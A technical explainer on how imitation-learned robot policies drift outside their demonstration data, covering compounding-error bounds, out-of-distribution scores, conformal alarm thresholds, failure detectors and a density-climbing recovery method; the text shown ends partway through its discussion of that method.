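# How robots recover from states outside their training data, and where recovery fails

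## Why a robot trained on demonstrations drifts away from them

Imitation learning programs a robot by example. A person performs the task, usually by operating the robot remotely, while a computer records the camera images and the person's commands. A neural network then learns to produce similar commands from similar images. The approach has become common in robotic manipulation (grasping and moving objects), partly because people do such tasks easily but struggle to write down rules for them. Its best-known weakness appears when the robot gets into a situation that none of the recordings cover. The network still issues a command, but its training doesn't ensure that the command is sensible, and a poor command can take the robot even further from the recorded situations. Recovery methods try to detect this drift and steer the robot back to situations the recordings cover, so that the original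 network can continue the task.

Suppose a robot arm has to pick up a cup from a table and drop it in a bin. The *state* at any moment is everything that matters for what happens next, which here means where the gripper, cup and bin are and whether the gripper is open. Doshi, Bagatella and Coros (2024), in *Problem Space Transformations for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation in Behavioural Cloning*, write the state as a list of poses (positions and orientations), first the gripper's and then each object's. A real robot seldom has that list. It usually has only an *observation*, made up of camera images and readings from its own joints, which reveals only part of the state. Many papers don't clearly distinguish states from observations. An *action* is a command for the next fraction of a second, such as "move the gripper 1 cm to the left", and a *policy* is the rule that maps the state or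 observation to an action.

A *demonstration* is one recorded run of the task, stored as a sequence of state-action pairs. In *Back to the Manifold* (Reichlin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2022), one of the first papers on this kind of recovery, a person used a virtual-reality hand controller to send the arm ten velocity commands a second, so ten seconds of moving a cup yields about a hundred pairs.

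*Behaviour cloning* turns the pairs into a policy by ordinary supervised learning, the same technique that trains an image classifier on labelled photographs. The states are the inputs and the person's actions are the labels. Write $\pi_\theta$ for a network with adjustable weights $\theta$, and $D$ for the set of recorded pairs. Training looks for the weights that minimise

$$\sum_{(s,a)\in D} \lVert \pi_\theta(s) - a \rVert^2 ,$$

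the squared distance between the network's action and the person's action, added up over every recorded moment. If the person moved the gripper 1 cm to the left and the network's output is 1.2 cm, that moment adds 0.04 to the sum. Newer policies often use other losses. A diffusion policy, for instance, turns random noise into a sequence of actions over several steps, and so can represent several different ways of doing the task. But it learns from the same kind of recorded pairs, and the sum still runs over recorded states and no others.

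### How small errors add up

Supervised learning assumes that the data a model receives in use come from the same distribution as its training data. This is often close enough to true for an image classifier, since its answer to one photograph does not affect which photograph comes next. A robot's policy breaks the assumption because its own actions influence the states on which it will be tested. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) centres its analysis on this problem.

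In the cup example, suppose the gripper comes down a centimetre too far to the right, so that one finger rests on the rim. The demonstrators always centred the gripper, so no recording shows a finger on the rim, and the robot's next command could be almost anything. It might tip the cup over, which would take the robot even further from the recordings.

*Covariate shift* is the difference between the states a policy learned from and the states it meets when it acts. *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* (2026) describes it as a gap between the distribution of observations in the demonstrations, on which training lowers the error, and the distribution the robot encounters when it runs the policy. This gap leads to *compounding error*, in which errors take the robot into unfamiliar states, where it makes more errors. Testing the network on held-out demonstrations does not expose the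 problem, because those also contain only states that the expert visited. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, therefore recommends testing the policy on complete runs of the task as well as measuring the usual validation error.

Ross and Bagnell also worked out how bad this can get. Count a mistake whenever the policy chooses a different action from the expert, and let $\epsilon$ be the average rate of mistakes *in the states the expert visits*. Charge every step a cost between 0 and 1, and let $J$ be the expected total cost over a task of $T$ steps. Then, for the learned policy $\pi$ and the expert $\pi^*$,

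$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon .$$

With a mistake rate of 0.001 over 100 steps, the extra cost can reach 100 × 100 × 0.001 = 10. If the steps were unconnected, like 100 separate photographs, the expected number of mistakes would be 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. The first figure is 100 times the second because the task has 100 steps.

The extra factor appears because, in the worst case, a single mistake spoils everything after it. If a policy makes all its mistakes on the first step, an average error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps means a 10% chance of a mistake at that step. A robot that never gets back on track then incurs the full cost of 1 at all 100 steps, so the expected total is 10% of 100, or 10, which is exactly the bound. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example with this arithmetic to show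 that the bound can't be tightened in general. The paper also gives a formula, from earlier work by Kääriäinen, for a milder case in which each prediction becomes the input to the next. At the same error rate and length, that formula gives about 4.7 mistakes, nearly fifty times the naive figure of 0.1.

A robot may do far better than this bound, which assumes that the policy performs as badly as possible once it leaves the expert's states. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell show that the extra cost grows only in proportion to $T$ when two conditions hold. First, the policy must have the low error rate in the states *it* visits, which is the reason for collecting corrective demonstrations there. Second, a single mistake must add little later cost if an expert takes over right after it. If that added cost is at most $u$, the policy's total extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$. With $u = 3$, the running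 figures give a bound of 0.3. Whether $u$ is small depends on the task, since an expert can recover from putting the cup down in the wrong place but not from dropping it on a stone floor.

Later theoretical work has produced both lower and higher estimates. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) found in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the quadratic growth comes partly from the choice of loss. They analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy for giving the expert's action a low probability. With this loss, the upper bound on the policy's shortfall grows linearly with task length, even without corrective data, if the expert is deterministic and the policy class contains the expert and applies one rule at every step.

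Counting mistakes doesn't work for robots, because their actions are continuous. A network that should output 1 cm will output 1.0003 cm. By a strict count it is wrong at every step, so $\epsilon$ is 1 and the bound becomes 10,000 for a task whose cost cannot exceed 100. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) instead measures errors as distances. It proves that for some tasks, the error during execution exceeds the error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even when the expert is smooth and predictable and the physical system is stable, meaning that the effect of a small push dies away by itself. In the paper's simulation of one such system, sending no commands eventually left smaller errors than every learned policy tested.

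The proof uses two possible systems that the demonstrations are too few to tell apart. A policy that imitates the expert well enough will destabilise one of them. This result applies to policies that are smooth and either deterministic or have only a fixed amount of noise added. More elaborate policies can avoid the problem, for example through *action chunking*, where the robot carries out several predicted actions before it uses a new observation. A related result is that if the physical system is unstable to begin with, no algorithm can rule out exponential growth in error using expert demonstrations alone. Demonstrations that are spread widely enough can rule it out.

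Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, compare the squared error in action on the expert's states with the squared error in state and action along the robot's own path. They say that errors compound exponentially when, over $T$ steps, the second is at least $C^T$ times the first, up to a constant, for some $C$ above 1. If $C$ is 1.05, the factor is about 131 over 100 steps. They prove that long enough action chunks prevent this exponential growth in stable systems. Many robot arms are roughly stable in this sense because a fast low-level controller pulls the gripper towards whatever position the policy commands.

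These are worst cases, and the evidence on ordinary tasks is more mixed. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) trained policies to pick up a simulated table leg, insert it and screw it in. They reasoned that if compounding error dominated, the robot should do better when it consulted the policy less often. With 100 demonstrations from a scripted expert it did, and it performed best when it carried out four actions before consulting the policy again. The best number of actions changed little between 200 and 1,000 demonstrations, and they concluded that compounding error had become a secondary influence.

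A more important cause was that human demonstrators pause, fidget and realign, relying on a memory that the policy lacks. A policy that receives only the last two camera frames has no record of how long it has been pausing. The simulated robot would hover near the table leg, repeating reasonable approach movements without ever grasping. Three rounds of corrective demonstrations mainly fixed missed insertions and failed screwing, and did not eliminate the hovering. A robot that hovers just as its demonstrators did is probably already close to the training data, so recovery methods that bring it closer would not help. *Dynamic Manipulation with World-Action Models via Counterfactual Planning* (2026) similarly lists missing information about timing and delayed motors among the causes of failure that gaps in the data do not explain.

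### Ways a state can be unfamiliar

Outside events can also take a robot away from its data, and what it can do about them varies a good deal.

The simplest case is a displaced arm. Someone may have bumped it, it may have started from a pose that no demonstration used, or its own errors may have moved it off course. The cup and the bin are still where they should be, so moving the arm back fixes the problem if the path is clear.

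A displaced object is harder to recover from than a displaced arm. If the cup stands in a corner of the table where no demonstrator put it, moving the arm alone won't return the robot to a familiar state. The robot has to push or carry the cup, which requires predicting how the cup will respond, and sometimes it cannot reach the cup at all. *Static In, Dynamic Out* (2026) separates this case from ordinary drift, since an object can move during the task even when every action of the robot was correct. *Dynamic Manipulation with World-Action Models* addresses an intermediate case, in which the arm's position and the cup's position are each common in the demonstrations but never occur together. Moving the arm alone may then be enough to restore a familiar pairing.

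In other cases the scene looks different because the lights are dimmer, there is a new tablecloth, or the camera has slipped a few degrees. The arm and the cup may be exactly where they were in a demonstration, but the image is new to the network, and moving the arm won't restore the original lighting. A new obstacle is partly a case of this kind. *Referring-Aware Visuomotor Policy Learning for Closed-Loop Manipulation* (Ma, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a pot that appears between a robot and the steak it is reaching for. The robot can go round the pot, but that new path may itself lie outside the demonstrations. In the paper's method, a person or a separate planning system supplies a point for the gripper to pass through.

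A change in physics is the least visible case. If the cup is full of water or the table is wet, the first image looks entirely familiar, but the robot's action has a different effect than usual. The robot can't undo the change by moving. It can only correct the resulting displacements, and the same cause may produce them again.

Finally, the task can reach a stage that nobody foresaw. For example, the cup may slip out of the gripper halfway to the bin, or the bin may be full. If the cup lands upright on the table, the robot may be able to move its arm back and start over, because every demonstration began with a cup standing on a table, but if the cup breaks, the robot has no familiar state to return to.

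### Density, support and the "training manifold"

All of this requires a way to tell familiar states from unfamiliar ones. Each recorded state can be plotted as a dot in a space with one axis for each number in the state. The gripper's position alone needs three axes, and the dots form a bundle of paths from the starting position to the cup and then to the bin. The *density* at a point is an estimate of how closely packed the dots are around it. The *support* is the region where the density is above zero.

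The support is awkward to use in practice. A common way to estimate density is to fit a set of bell curves to the dots, but a bell curve never reaches zero, so every state would count as supported unless a threshold is set. Doshi and colleagues define the "in-distribution manifold" as all states whose estimated density is at or above a chosen threshold. *Training manifold* is a looser name for the same kind of region. In mathematics, a manifold is a space that looks flat when you zoom in far enough, as the surface of a globe does. Most recovery methods estimate only a density or a distance to the data, not a manifold in this sense.

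A state is therefore in-distribution only relative to a measure, a threshold and a choice of coordinates. If the cup and the gripper are both 30 cm to the left of anywhere they were in the training data, the state is new in coordinates fixed to the table, but the cup's position is unchanged in coordinates fixed to the gripper. Doshi and colleagues found that rewriting the state in the gripper's coordinates helped cloned policies on some tasks that began outside the original data.

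Drift matters for safety because the training loss has no term for unfamiliar states. The network's output there is a by-product of fitting it elsewhere, and nothing keeps that output small or cautious. If the command is wrong, the robot's motors still carry it out, and the next command arrives a tenth of a second later. *ELLIPSE* (2026), a paper on robot navigation, names collision and rollover as the possible results. Plain behaviour cloning also gives no warning, since the network outputs an action but no measure of how far the state is from the data. Someone has to add that warning and decide whether the robot should then stop, ask for help or try to return to familiar states.

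### The recovery loop

Methods that try to get back differ in almost every detail, but most of them run some version of the same loop beside the *base policy*, the one trained on the task:

1. Compute a score for the current state, or for a state that a model predicts will come next. It may be a density, where low means unfamiliar, or an *out-of-distribution score*, where high does.
2. Compare the score with a threshold. On the familiar side of it, the base policy's action goes to the motors as usual.
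3. On the unfamiliar side, choose an action that should make the coming states more familiar. The component that does this is the *recovery policy*.
4. Repeat until the score is back on the familiar side, then hand control to the base policy.

If the gripper were a few centimetres to one side of the cup, the loop would detect the low density, move the gripper towards the demonstrated paths and let the base policy finish the grasp. Some methods switch between policies gradually. Reichlin and colleagues take a weighted average of the two policies' actions, with more weight on the recovery policy as the density falls.

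The recovery policy is appealing largely because it does not have to do the task itself. It only has to reach a state from which the base policy can. The loop checks whether it has reached such a state only indirectly, through the score, so the hand-over works only if the base policy is competent in states scored as familiar.

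## Measuring how far a robot is from its training data

The recovery loop begins by reducing an observation to a single number for how familiar it is. This would be easy if the robot observed only its gripper's position, because three coordinates fit on a plot, but policies that use cameras take in far more. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) worked with observations of 274 numbers for a simulated task (placing a square nut on a peg) and 4,176 numbers for folding a real towel. With so many dimensions, even thousands of recorded observations leave nearly all of the space empty, so the robot has to estimate familiarity in places where it has no data.

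### Density and distance

A *mixture of Gaussians* describes the data as a sum of $K$ bell curves,

$$p(s)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\mathcal N(s;\mu_k,\Sigma_k),$$

where curve $k$ has centre $\mu_k$, spread $\Sigma_k$ and a share $w_k$ of the data. Fitting picks the values that make the recorded states as probable as possible. Take a single curve with a standard deviation of 2 cm and a gripper 6 cm from its centre. The density there is $e^{-36/8}$, about 1.1% of the peak.

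Evaluating a few bell curves takes very little computation while the robot runs. The slope of the log-density also gives a direction to move in. In the example, it points back to the centre and gets steeper as the gripper moves further away. If the state is the gripper's position, the robot can move that way. With several curves, the direction is a blend of the pulls towards their centres. Mixtures are hard to fit to large observations, because one unrestricted spread matrix for the towel observations would have almost nine million separate entries to estimate. They therefore suit short lists of poses or heavily compressed images.

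Distance to the nearest demonstration needs no fitted curves. Sun and Song (2025), in *Latent Policy Barrier*, pass each observation through the policy's own image encoder, the part of the network that compresses images into a short code $z$. Their score is

$$\delta(z)=\lVert z-z^{\text{NN}}\rVert^2,$$

where $z^{\text{NN}}$ is the closest code from any demonstration. The method needs the encoder and a stored code for every demonstrated observation, and it searches that store at every decision. A cheaper relative, PCA-kmeans, compresses the codes further, groups them into 64 clusters and measures the distance to the nearest cluster centre.

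The downhill direction of $\delta$ points straight at the nearest demonstrated code, but a robot can't set its code directly. It can only move its motors and see what the camera shows next. Every score computed from images has this problem, because its gradient gives the desired change in the image but not the command that would produce it. Sun and Song use a dynamics model to convert the desired change into a command.

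### Scores based on a network's mistakes

Other scores rely on the fact that a network usually does badly on inputs unlike those it trained on. The simplest is *reconstruction error*. An encoder $E$ compresses the observation $O$, a decoder $D$ reconstructs it, and the score is $\lVert O-D(E(O))\rVert^2$. This requires one extra network, trained on familiar observations, and one pass through it per decision. The score can be high because of a busy tablecloth that is hard to reconstruct but irrelevant to the task, and it may be low for a strange arrangement of ordinary objects.

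*Random network distillation* (RND) gives the network a stranger exercise. A target network $g$ has random weights that never change, and a second network $f$ learns to copy its outputs on familiar data. The score is

$$\lVert f(O)-g(O)\rVert^2 .$$

The target's outputs are arbitrary and serve only as something $f$ is trained to match on familiar observations and not elsewhere. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, use the unsquared length and apply it to the policy's image codes. Raw images worked significantly worse in their tests. RND requires two network passes. It has a gradient, but following it leads to points where the two networks agree, which aren't necessarily closer to a demonstration.

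Xu and colleagues introduced *logpZO*, which uses a flow model, a network that learns to carry data points to random noise. Training pairs an observation $O$ with Gaussian noise $Z$, picks a point $O+s(Z-O)$ on the line between them, and teaches the network $f$ to predict the direction $Z-O$. While the robot runs, the method takes one step and squares the length of the result:

$$\hat Z=O+f(O,0),\qquad \text{score}=\lVert \hat Z\rVert^2 .$$

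Familiar observations should land where Gaussian noise is common, and unfamiliar ones should land further out. This method avoids computing an exact density, which requires an integral that is hard to estimate in high dimensions.

The one-step score can be interpreted more simply, as something like a reconstruction error. At $s=0$ the network receives $O$ itself and no information about the noise paired with it. The noise averages zero, so the best prediction is $-O$, and $\hat Z$ should be close to zero for any familiar observation. If the method instead followed the full flow, a familiar observation of 274 numbers should score around 274, so a threshold chosen for one version would not work for the other. One evaluation took 0.03 to 0.04 seconds on a workstation graphics card. The gradient with respect to the observation is available, but as usual, a change in the image still has to be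 converted into a robot command.

*Ensemble disagreement* concerns the policy more than the state. Several networks train on the same data from different random starts. They tend to agree where the data settle the answer and to diverge elsewhere. For policies that output one action, the score can be the average of $\lVert\pi_i(O)-\pi_j(O)\rVert^2$ over all pairs. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, adapt this to flow policies, which build an action from noise in $N$ small steps. They compare the networks' velocities $v$, the pushes applied to the same half-finished action $x_\ell$:

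$$u(O)=\frac{1}{M(M-1)N}\sum_{i\neq j}\sum_{\ell}\frac{s_\ell}{1-s_\ell}\,\lVert v_i(x_\ell,O)-v_j(x_\ell,O)\rVert^2 ,$$

averaged over random starting noise. Here $M$ is the number of networks and $s_\ell$ runs from 0 (noise) towards 1 (finished action). The weight comes from an exact formula for the divergence between two flow models. With ten steps it rises from 0 at the first to 9 at the last, so late disagreements count most. The price is running several networks at every decision, which is one reason Xu and colleagues left ensembles out of their comparison. A gradient has to pass through all of them, and it leads towards agreement, including agreement on a wrong action.

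No score is best everywhere, and the choice may matter less than you would expect from the number of candidates. In *GUARD*, Gupta, Wu and colleagues (2026) swapped scores within one steering method on a simulated door-opening task. The success rate was 95% with logpZO and 89% to 91% with RND, reconstruction error and disagreement among dynamics models.

### Setting the threshold

Turning a score into an alarm requires a threshold, and a "5% false-alarm rate" can refer to each step or to the whole run. Suppose the cup task takes 100 steps, and at each step 5% of good runs exceed the threshold. If the steps were independent, a good run would have a $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%, chance of finishing without an alarm, so the detector would interrupt about 99.4% of good runs. To interrupt only 5% of them, the false-alarm rate per step would have to be about 0.05%.

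Real scores are not independent, because consecutive camera frames look much alike. If all the alarms fell in the same few runs, as few as 5% of runs could have an alarm, though the average would still be five alarms per run.

*Conformal calibration* controls the rate per run. In its simplest form, the robot completes $M$ successful runs, and the method notes the highest score in each. For a false-alarm rate of $\delta$, the threshold is the value at position

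$$\lceil (M+1)(1-\delta)\rceil$$

when those highest scores stand in ascending order. With 50 runs and $\delta=0.05$ this is position 49, the second-highest value. A new successful run is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking, and only the top two places trigger an alarm. The chance is 2 in 51, or 3.9%.

The method makes no assumption about the shape of the scores' distribution, but it needs enough runs. A 5% guarantee takes at least 19, and robot experiments often have fewer. With ten runs, the formula for a 5% rate puts the threshold at the eleventh-ranked score, which does not exist. The lowest rate that ten runs can support is 1 in 11, about 9%. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) sets thresholds at the 95th percentile using 50 runs for each simulated task but only 10 for the real one.

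The guarantee also assumes that the new run comes from the same distribution as the calibration runs, with the same policy, robot, objects and lighting. The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can give a higher rate. The runs that train the score must be separate from those that set the threshold, but Römer, Kobras and colleagues relax this condition in practice because reusing the runs worked well. *ActProbe* (2026) departs much further from the same-distribution assumption. It sets its threshold entirely on simulated runs, for a nominal rate of 15%, and applies it to a real humanoid robot.

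The guarantee does not ensure that a detector catches failures; even one that never raises an alarm satisfies it. The guarantee also does not hold in unfamiliar conditions, which are the conditions recovery methods are meant to handle.

A single threshold for the whole run can be too blunt, since scores are often low at the start and higher later. Xu and colleagues therefore use a band that changes over time. They split the successful runs in two, average the first group's scores at each moment to get $\mu_t$, and find how far each run in the second group rises above that average at its worst moment. The 95th percentile of those excesses, $h$, sets the threshold $\mu_t+h\,c_t$, where $c_t$ lets the band be wider at some moments than at others. (Their appendix prints the excess as the average minus the score, but an upper limit needs the reverse.)

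Römer, Kobras and colleagues point out a drawback of thresholds that depend on elapsed time. A robot that grasps an object only at the second attempt does everything afterwards late, so the method compares its scores with those from the wrong moments. A robot that has just recovered is also late, so it may set off the alarm again while doing well.

### Two detectors that need no examples of failure

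Xu and colleagues built FAIL-Detect, which combines this conformal band with a score learned from successful demonstrations. They tested nine scores on four simulated tasks and two real tasks, in which a pair of robot arms folded a towel or wiped up a spill. To make conditions unfamiliar in simulation, they raised the camera by 10 cm partway through a run. In the real folding task, they crumpled the towel and put a blue spatula beside it. In the spill task, they replaced the usual white or grey towel with a green one.

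They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failed runs that the detector flags and the share of successful runs that it leaves alone. Guessing gives 50%. With the best detection score chosen separately for each setting, accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. Anyone who commits to one score in advance should expect lower accuracy. logpZO was the most consistent score, with RND close behind. Another method, STAC, draws 256 possible action sequences at every step and checks whether successive plans agree, which took 1.45 seconds per step. In nearly all the simulated settings, it raised its alarms only after an average successful run would have finished.

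The real-robot results also depended heavily on calibration. When the band came only from runs in familiar conditions, most scores flagged most runs in unfamiliar conditions, at times including nearly every successful run. Calibrating separately in each new setting helped, but that requires collecting successful runs there first. For five of the eight real-robot thresholds, fewer than 19 runs set the band's width, which is too few for a strict 5% guarantee.

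Römer, Kobras and colleagues tried to reduce false alarms by combining the RND score with a measure of the policy's uncertainty. Their system, FIPER, sums each measure over recent steps and raises an alarm only when both totals exceed their thresholds. To measure uncertainty, it samples a batch of action sequences from the policy, sorts the predicted gripper positions into bins and computes the entropy, $-\sum_c p_c\log_2 p_c$, where $p_c$ is the share of samples in bin $c$. Suppose 32 samples go round a pot, half to the left and half to the right. If each half falls into its own bin, the entropy is only 1 bit, even though the two paths are far apart. If every sample falls into a different bin, the entropy is 5 bits.

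They tested it on three simulated and two real tasks, with 50 calibration runs for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. The averages were:

| Detector | Failed runs flagged | Successful runs left alone | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA-kmeans | 99% | 24% | 61% |
| RND on image codes | 89% | 45% | 67% |
| STAC | 52% | 83% | 68% |
| logpZO | 55% | 84% | 69% |
| Action entropy | 92% | 56% | 74% |
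| FIPER | 92% | 65% | 78% |

Each detector used the window length and type of threshold that gave it the best results on these tasks, so all of the results are optimistic. FIPER's best threshold was set separately for each step, so it gives no guarantee for a whole run, and it interrupted about a third of the successful runs. With the conformal band instead, FIPER left 84% of successful runs uninterrupted but detected only 72% of failures. Many of the test runs took place in altered conditions, where the per-run guarantee wouldn't apply.

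This family of methods did much worse on a faster task. In *PREFAIL*, Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues (2026) had a real robot arm carry a box on a flat plate at full joint speed, with only friction holding the box in place. They ran FAIL-Detect with several scores, including logpZO, RND and PCA-kmeans. These versions caught every failure, but only about half of their alarms were correct. Their accuracy equalled their precision, which at perfect recall means that they flagged every run. The alarms typically came 20% to 30% of the way through the movement. The team's own detector tracks how the box slides on the plate, but it learns from labelled failures, which FAIL-Detect and FIPER don't need.

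### Unfamiliar, about to fail, or already failed

These detectors use a measure of unfamiliarity to predict failure, but either often occurs without the other. In the FIPER experiments, the block-sorting policy still succeeded in 57% of runs with altered block sizes and box positions. A recovery method that intervened whenever the scene looked new would have interrupted all of those successful runs.

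Failure in familiar conditions was just as common on another task, in which the policy pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. The policy failed in 60% of runs with the original block and 71% with altered ones. Based on the published counts, a detector that flagged every run with an altered block, and no others, would catch about 54% of the failures and not flag about 58% of the successes, which is barely better than chance. A run that starts normally can still drift into unfamiliar states, so a score computed at every step can use information that this detector lacks.

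Sometimes the camera can't show the difference until late in the task. In FIPER's rope-folding task, turning the rope about its own axis changed how it bent. The first images didn't show this, and the problem became visible only after the robot had laid down one end and the rope sprang back. *EqC* (2026) lists slipping contacts, hidden objects and accumulated control errors as other causes of failure in ordinary conditions. It argues that a person should take over when the policy is failing, whether or not the scene looks new, so it labels its test runs only by whether they succeeded.

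The difference between "will fail" and "has failed" is easiest to see in Shangguan and colleagues' carrying task. They replayed each failed run with an emergency stop at different moments to find the last one at which stopping still saved the box. An alarm between that moment and the box's fall correctly predicts the failure but comes too late for an emergency stop to prevent it. Many of FAIL-Detect's clearest alarms came even later, as the nut slipped from the gripper or the hammer fell between two arms.

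A run can also fail without ever looking strange, as the hovering robot in Zeng and colleagues' experiments probably did. A setback can look like failure even when the robot can still finish the task. In one of Xu and colleagues' tests, a person pulled the towel out of place after the first fold. The training data included some recoveries of this kind, and the policy could sometimes refold the towel and finish.

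Detectors trained on whole runs can misjudge such recoveries too. *Foresight* (2026) trained a failure detector on real-robot runs of one policy and tested it on runs of another, measuring the chance that a failed run scores higher than a successful one, where 0.5 is guessing. Training on $\pi_{0.5}$, a large vision-language-action model, and testing on a policy called ACT gave 0.94, while the reverse gave 0.56. The paper suggests that ACT's runs contained little recovery behaviour, so the detector may have mistaken $\pi_{0.5}$'s recoveries for failures.

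## Climbing the density of the demonstrations: the original method

A familiarity score computed from camera images gives the desired change in the image but not the motor command that would produce it. Reichlin and colleagues avoided this problem by training a network whose output shifts by the same distance and in the same direction as the arm. If the arm moves 1 cm to the left, so does the output, and any direction computed in the output space is therefore already an arm movement. They then estimated the density of the demonstrations in that space and moved the arm in the direction that increased it.

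### An encoder whose codes move with the arm

The network is an encoder $E$ that compresses a camera image $s$ into a code $z=E(s)$ of three numbers. An action $a$ is also three numbers, a small displacement of the gripper along three axes. Write $T(s,a)$ for the image the camera records after the action. The encoder should satisfy

$$E(T(s,a)) = E(s)+a .$$

This property is called *translational equivariance*. A function is equivariant if a change to its input produces a matching change in its output. (An image classifier usually aims for invariance instead, since a cat is still a cat when it moves across the photograph.)

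Training uses recorded triples of an image, an action and the next image, and looks for the encoder weights that minimise

$$\sum_{(s,a,s')} \lVert E(s')-E(s)-a\rVert^2 .$$

Suppose the encoder gives an image the code (30, 10, 20), in centimetres, and the arm then moves 1 cm in the negative direction along the first axis. The next code should be (29, 10, 20). If it is (29.2, 10.1, 20), the pair adds 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05 to the sum.

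The method uses the recorded commands instead of images labeled with gripper positions. The loss compares only differences between codes, so adding the same constant to every code would not change the loss. Reichlin and colleagues added a second term that places the robot's starting pose at the origin, which makes the codes easier to interpret. The learned codes approximate gripper positions. When the team plotted the codes from the demonstrations, the plot preserved the shape of the table and the relative positions of the objects.

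If $\rho(z)$ is the density of the demonstrations at code $z$, the recovery policy is

$$\pi_R(s)=\eta\,\nabla_z\,\rho(E(s)),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the movement. At each step, the robot encodes the current image, computes the uphill direction at that code and sends it to the arm as a displacement. The next code will be $z+a$, so a small enough movement takes the code uphill. An ordinary encoder gives no such assurance. Moving the arm 1 cm to the left might shift its code in any direction, and in a different direction elsewhere on the table, which is why Sun and Song needed a dynamics model. Here the recovery policy requires no training of its own once the encoder and the density are ready.

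Most robot arms can calculate their gripper's position from their joint sensors, so on these arms the encoder largely recovers a known quantity. It would be more useful on a robot without accurate joint readings, or as a step towards representing things joint sensors don't measure.

The encoder also has to be accurate in places the demonstrations never reached. If it had trained only on images from the demonstrations, its codes would be least reliable when the arm strayed from them. The team therefore made six separate recordings in which the arm moved as evenly as possible around the space, for a total of 1,741 steps, or about three minutes at ten steps a second. The arm also handled the object, so that the encoder would learn to leave the object's position out of the code. The robot can therefore recover from a state outside the base policy's training data, provided that the encoder's data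 cover it.

On a real arm the equation holds only approximately. A single image doesn't show how fast the arm is moving, and the displacement a command produces depends partly on the joint angles. The equation also fails when something blocks the arm. If the gripper is pressing on the table, a command to move down changes almost nothing in the image, but the equation still requires the code to move down.

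### A density for each starting layout

A gripper above the left edge of the table is in a familiar position if the cup is there, but not if the cup is on the right. A single density over gripper positions would not account for the cup's position, so Reichlin and colleagues used a *mixture density network*, which takes an input and outputs the centres, spreads and weights of a mixture of Gaussians. An image with the cup on the left should produce Gaussians along the route to the left side of the table. Training adjusts the network to maximise the average log density at the codes recorded in the demonstrations.

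The network's inputs are the first image of the run and whether the gripper is open or closed. The current image is left out because it shows the gripper. During training, the recorded code always matches the gripper's position in that image, so the network could score very well by reading off the position and centering a very narrow bell curve on it. In three dimensions, a curve with a spread of 1 mm has a peak 125,000 times as high as one with a spread of 5 cm. After such training, the density peak would move with the gripper, and every position would look familiar.

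The first image avoids this because it shows the cup but not where the gripper will be later. But it goes out of date if someone moves the cup during the run. Other recovery methods have the same limitation.

The state of the gripper indicates the stage of the task, since the gripper should be open on the way to the cup and closed on the way to the bin. Without this input, an open, empty gripper halfway to the bin would look normal. But the input is the same whether the gripper has closed on the cup or on nothing, so after a failed grasp the density would still be higher along the route to the bin, even though the robot has nothing to drop there.

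Mixture density networks are notoriously unstable to train. The team found that adding a decoder helped, by making the network reconstruct its input image as well as predict the density.

A density built from recorded steps also depends on how fast the demonstrators moved. At ten steps per second, a hand moving at 20 cm per second leaves a recorded state every 2 cm, and one moving at 2 cm per second leaves a state every 2 mm. Other things being equal, the density is ten times as high along the slow stretch, so climbing it leads partly towards places where people slowed down. This probably helps just above the cup, where demonstrators take care to line up the gripper, but less so where they merely hesitated.

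### Blending the two policies

The robot computes an action from each policy at every step and executes a weighted average,

$$\tilde\pi(s)=\bar\rho\,\pi(s)+(1-\bar\rho)\,\pi_R(s), \qquad \bar\rho=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\rho(z)+\varepsilon)/\tau}} ,$$

where $\pi$ is the base policy. The weight $\bar\rho$ comes from a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The offset $\varepsilon$ determines where the switch between the policies happens, and the temperature $\tau$ determines how gradual it is. The paper reports $\varepsilon=2.0$ and $\tau=0.5$.

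These settings don't work with the formula as printed, though the paper doesn't mention this. A density is never negative, so the base policy's weight is lowest at $\rho=0$, where it is $1/(1+e^{-4})$, or about 0.98. The recovery policy would therefore never contribute more than 2% of the action, however far the arm strayed.

The settings make sense if $\rho$ in this formula stands for the logarithm of the density. The two policies then have equal weight where the log-density is −2. The base policy has 88% of the weight at −1 and 12% at −3, which is a reasonable hand-over. The sign of the offset may instead be misprinted, since subtracting the offset would put the switch at a density of 2. The log-density seems more likely, partly because the training loss already computes it, but this is an inference from the arithmetic.

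On either reading, the offset works only for the units in which the team measured distance. Density in three dimensions is an amount per unit of volume, and a cubic metre contains a million cubic centimetres. Switching from metres to centimetres would therefore divide every density by a million and lower every log-density by 13.8, enough for the recovery policy to take over in nearly every state. If the team had measured in centimetres, switching to metres would raise every log-density by the same amount, and the recovery policy would take over in almost none.

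### The pull weakens with distance

The choice between density and log-density matters even more for the recovery movement itself. Take one bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. At a distance $d$ from its centre, the slope of the density is proportional to

$$d\,e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2} .$$

A Gaussian density is steepest one standard deviation from its centre. At four standard deviations, its slope is about 450 times smaller. The recovery policy, as printed, moves the arm at a speed proportional to this slope, so the arm moves very slowly when it is far from the demonstrations.

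The slope of the log-density is $d/\sigma^2$, so it grows in proportion to the distance $d$, like the pull of a stretched spring. It is four times as large at four standard deviations as at one.

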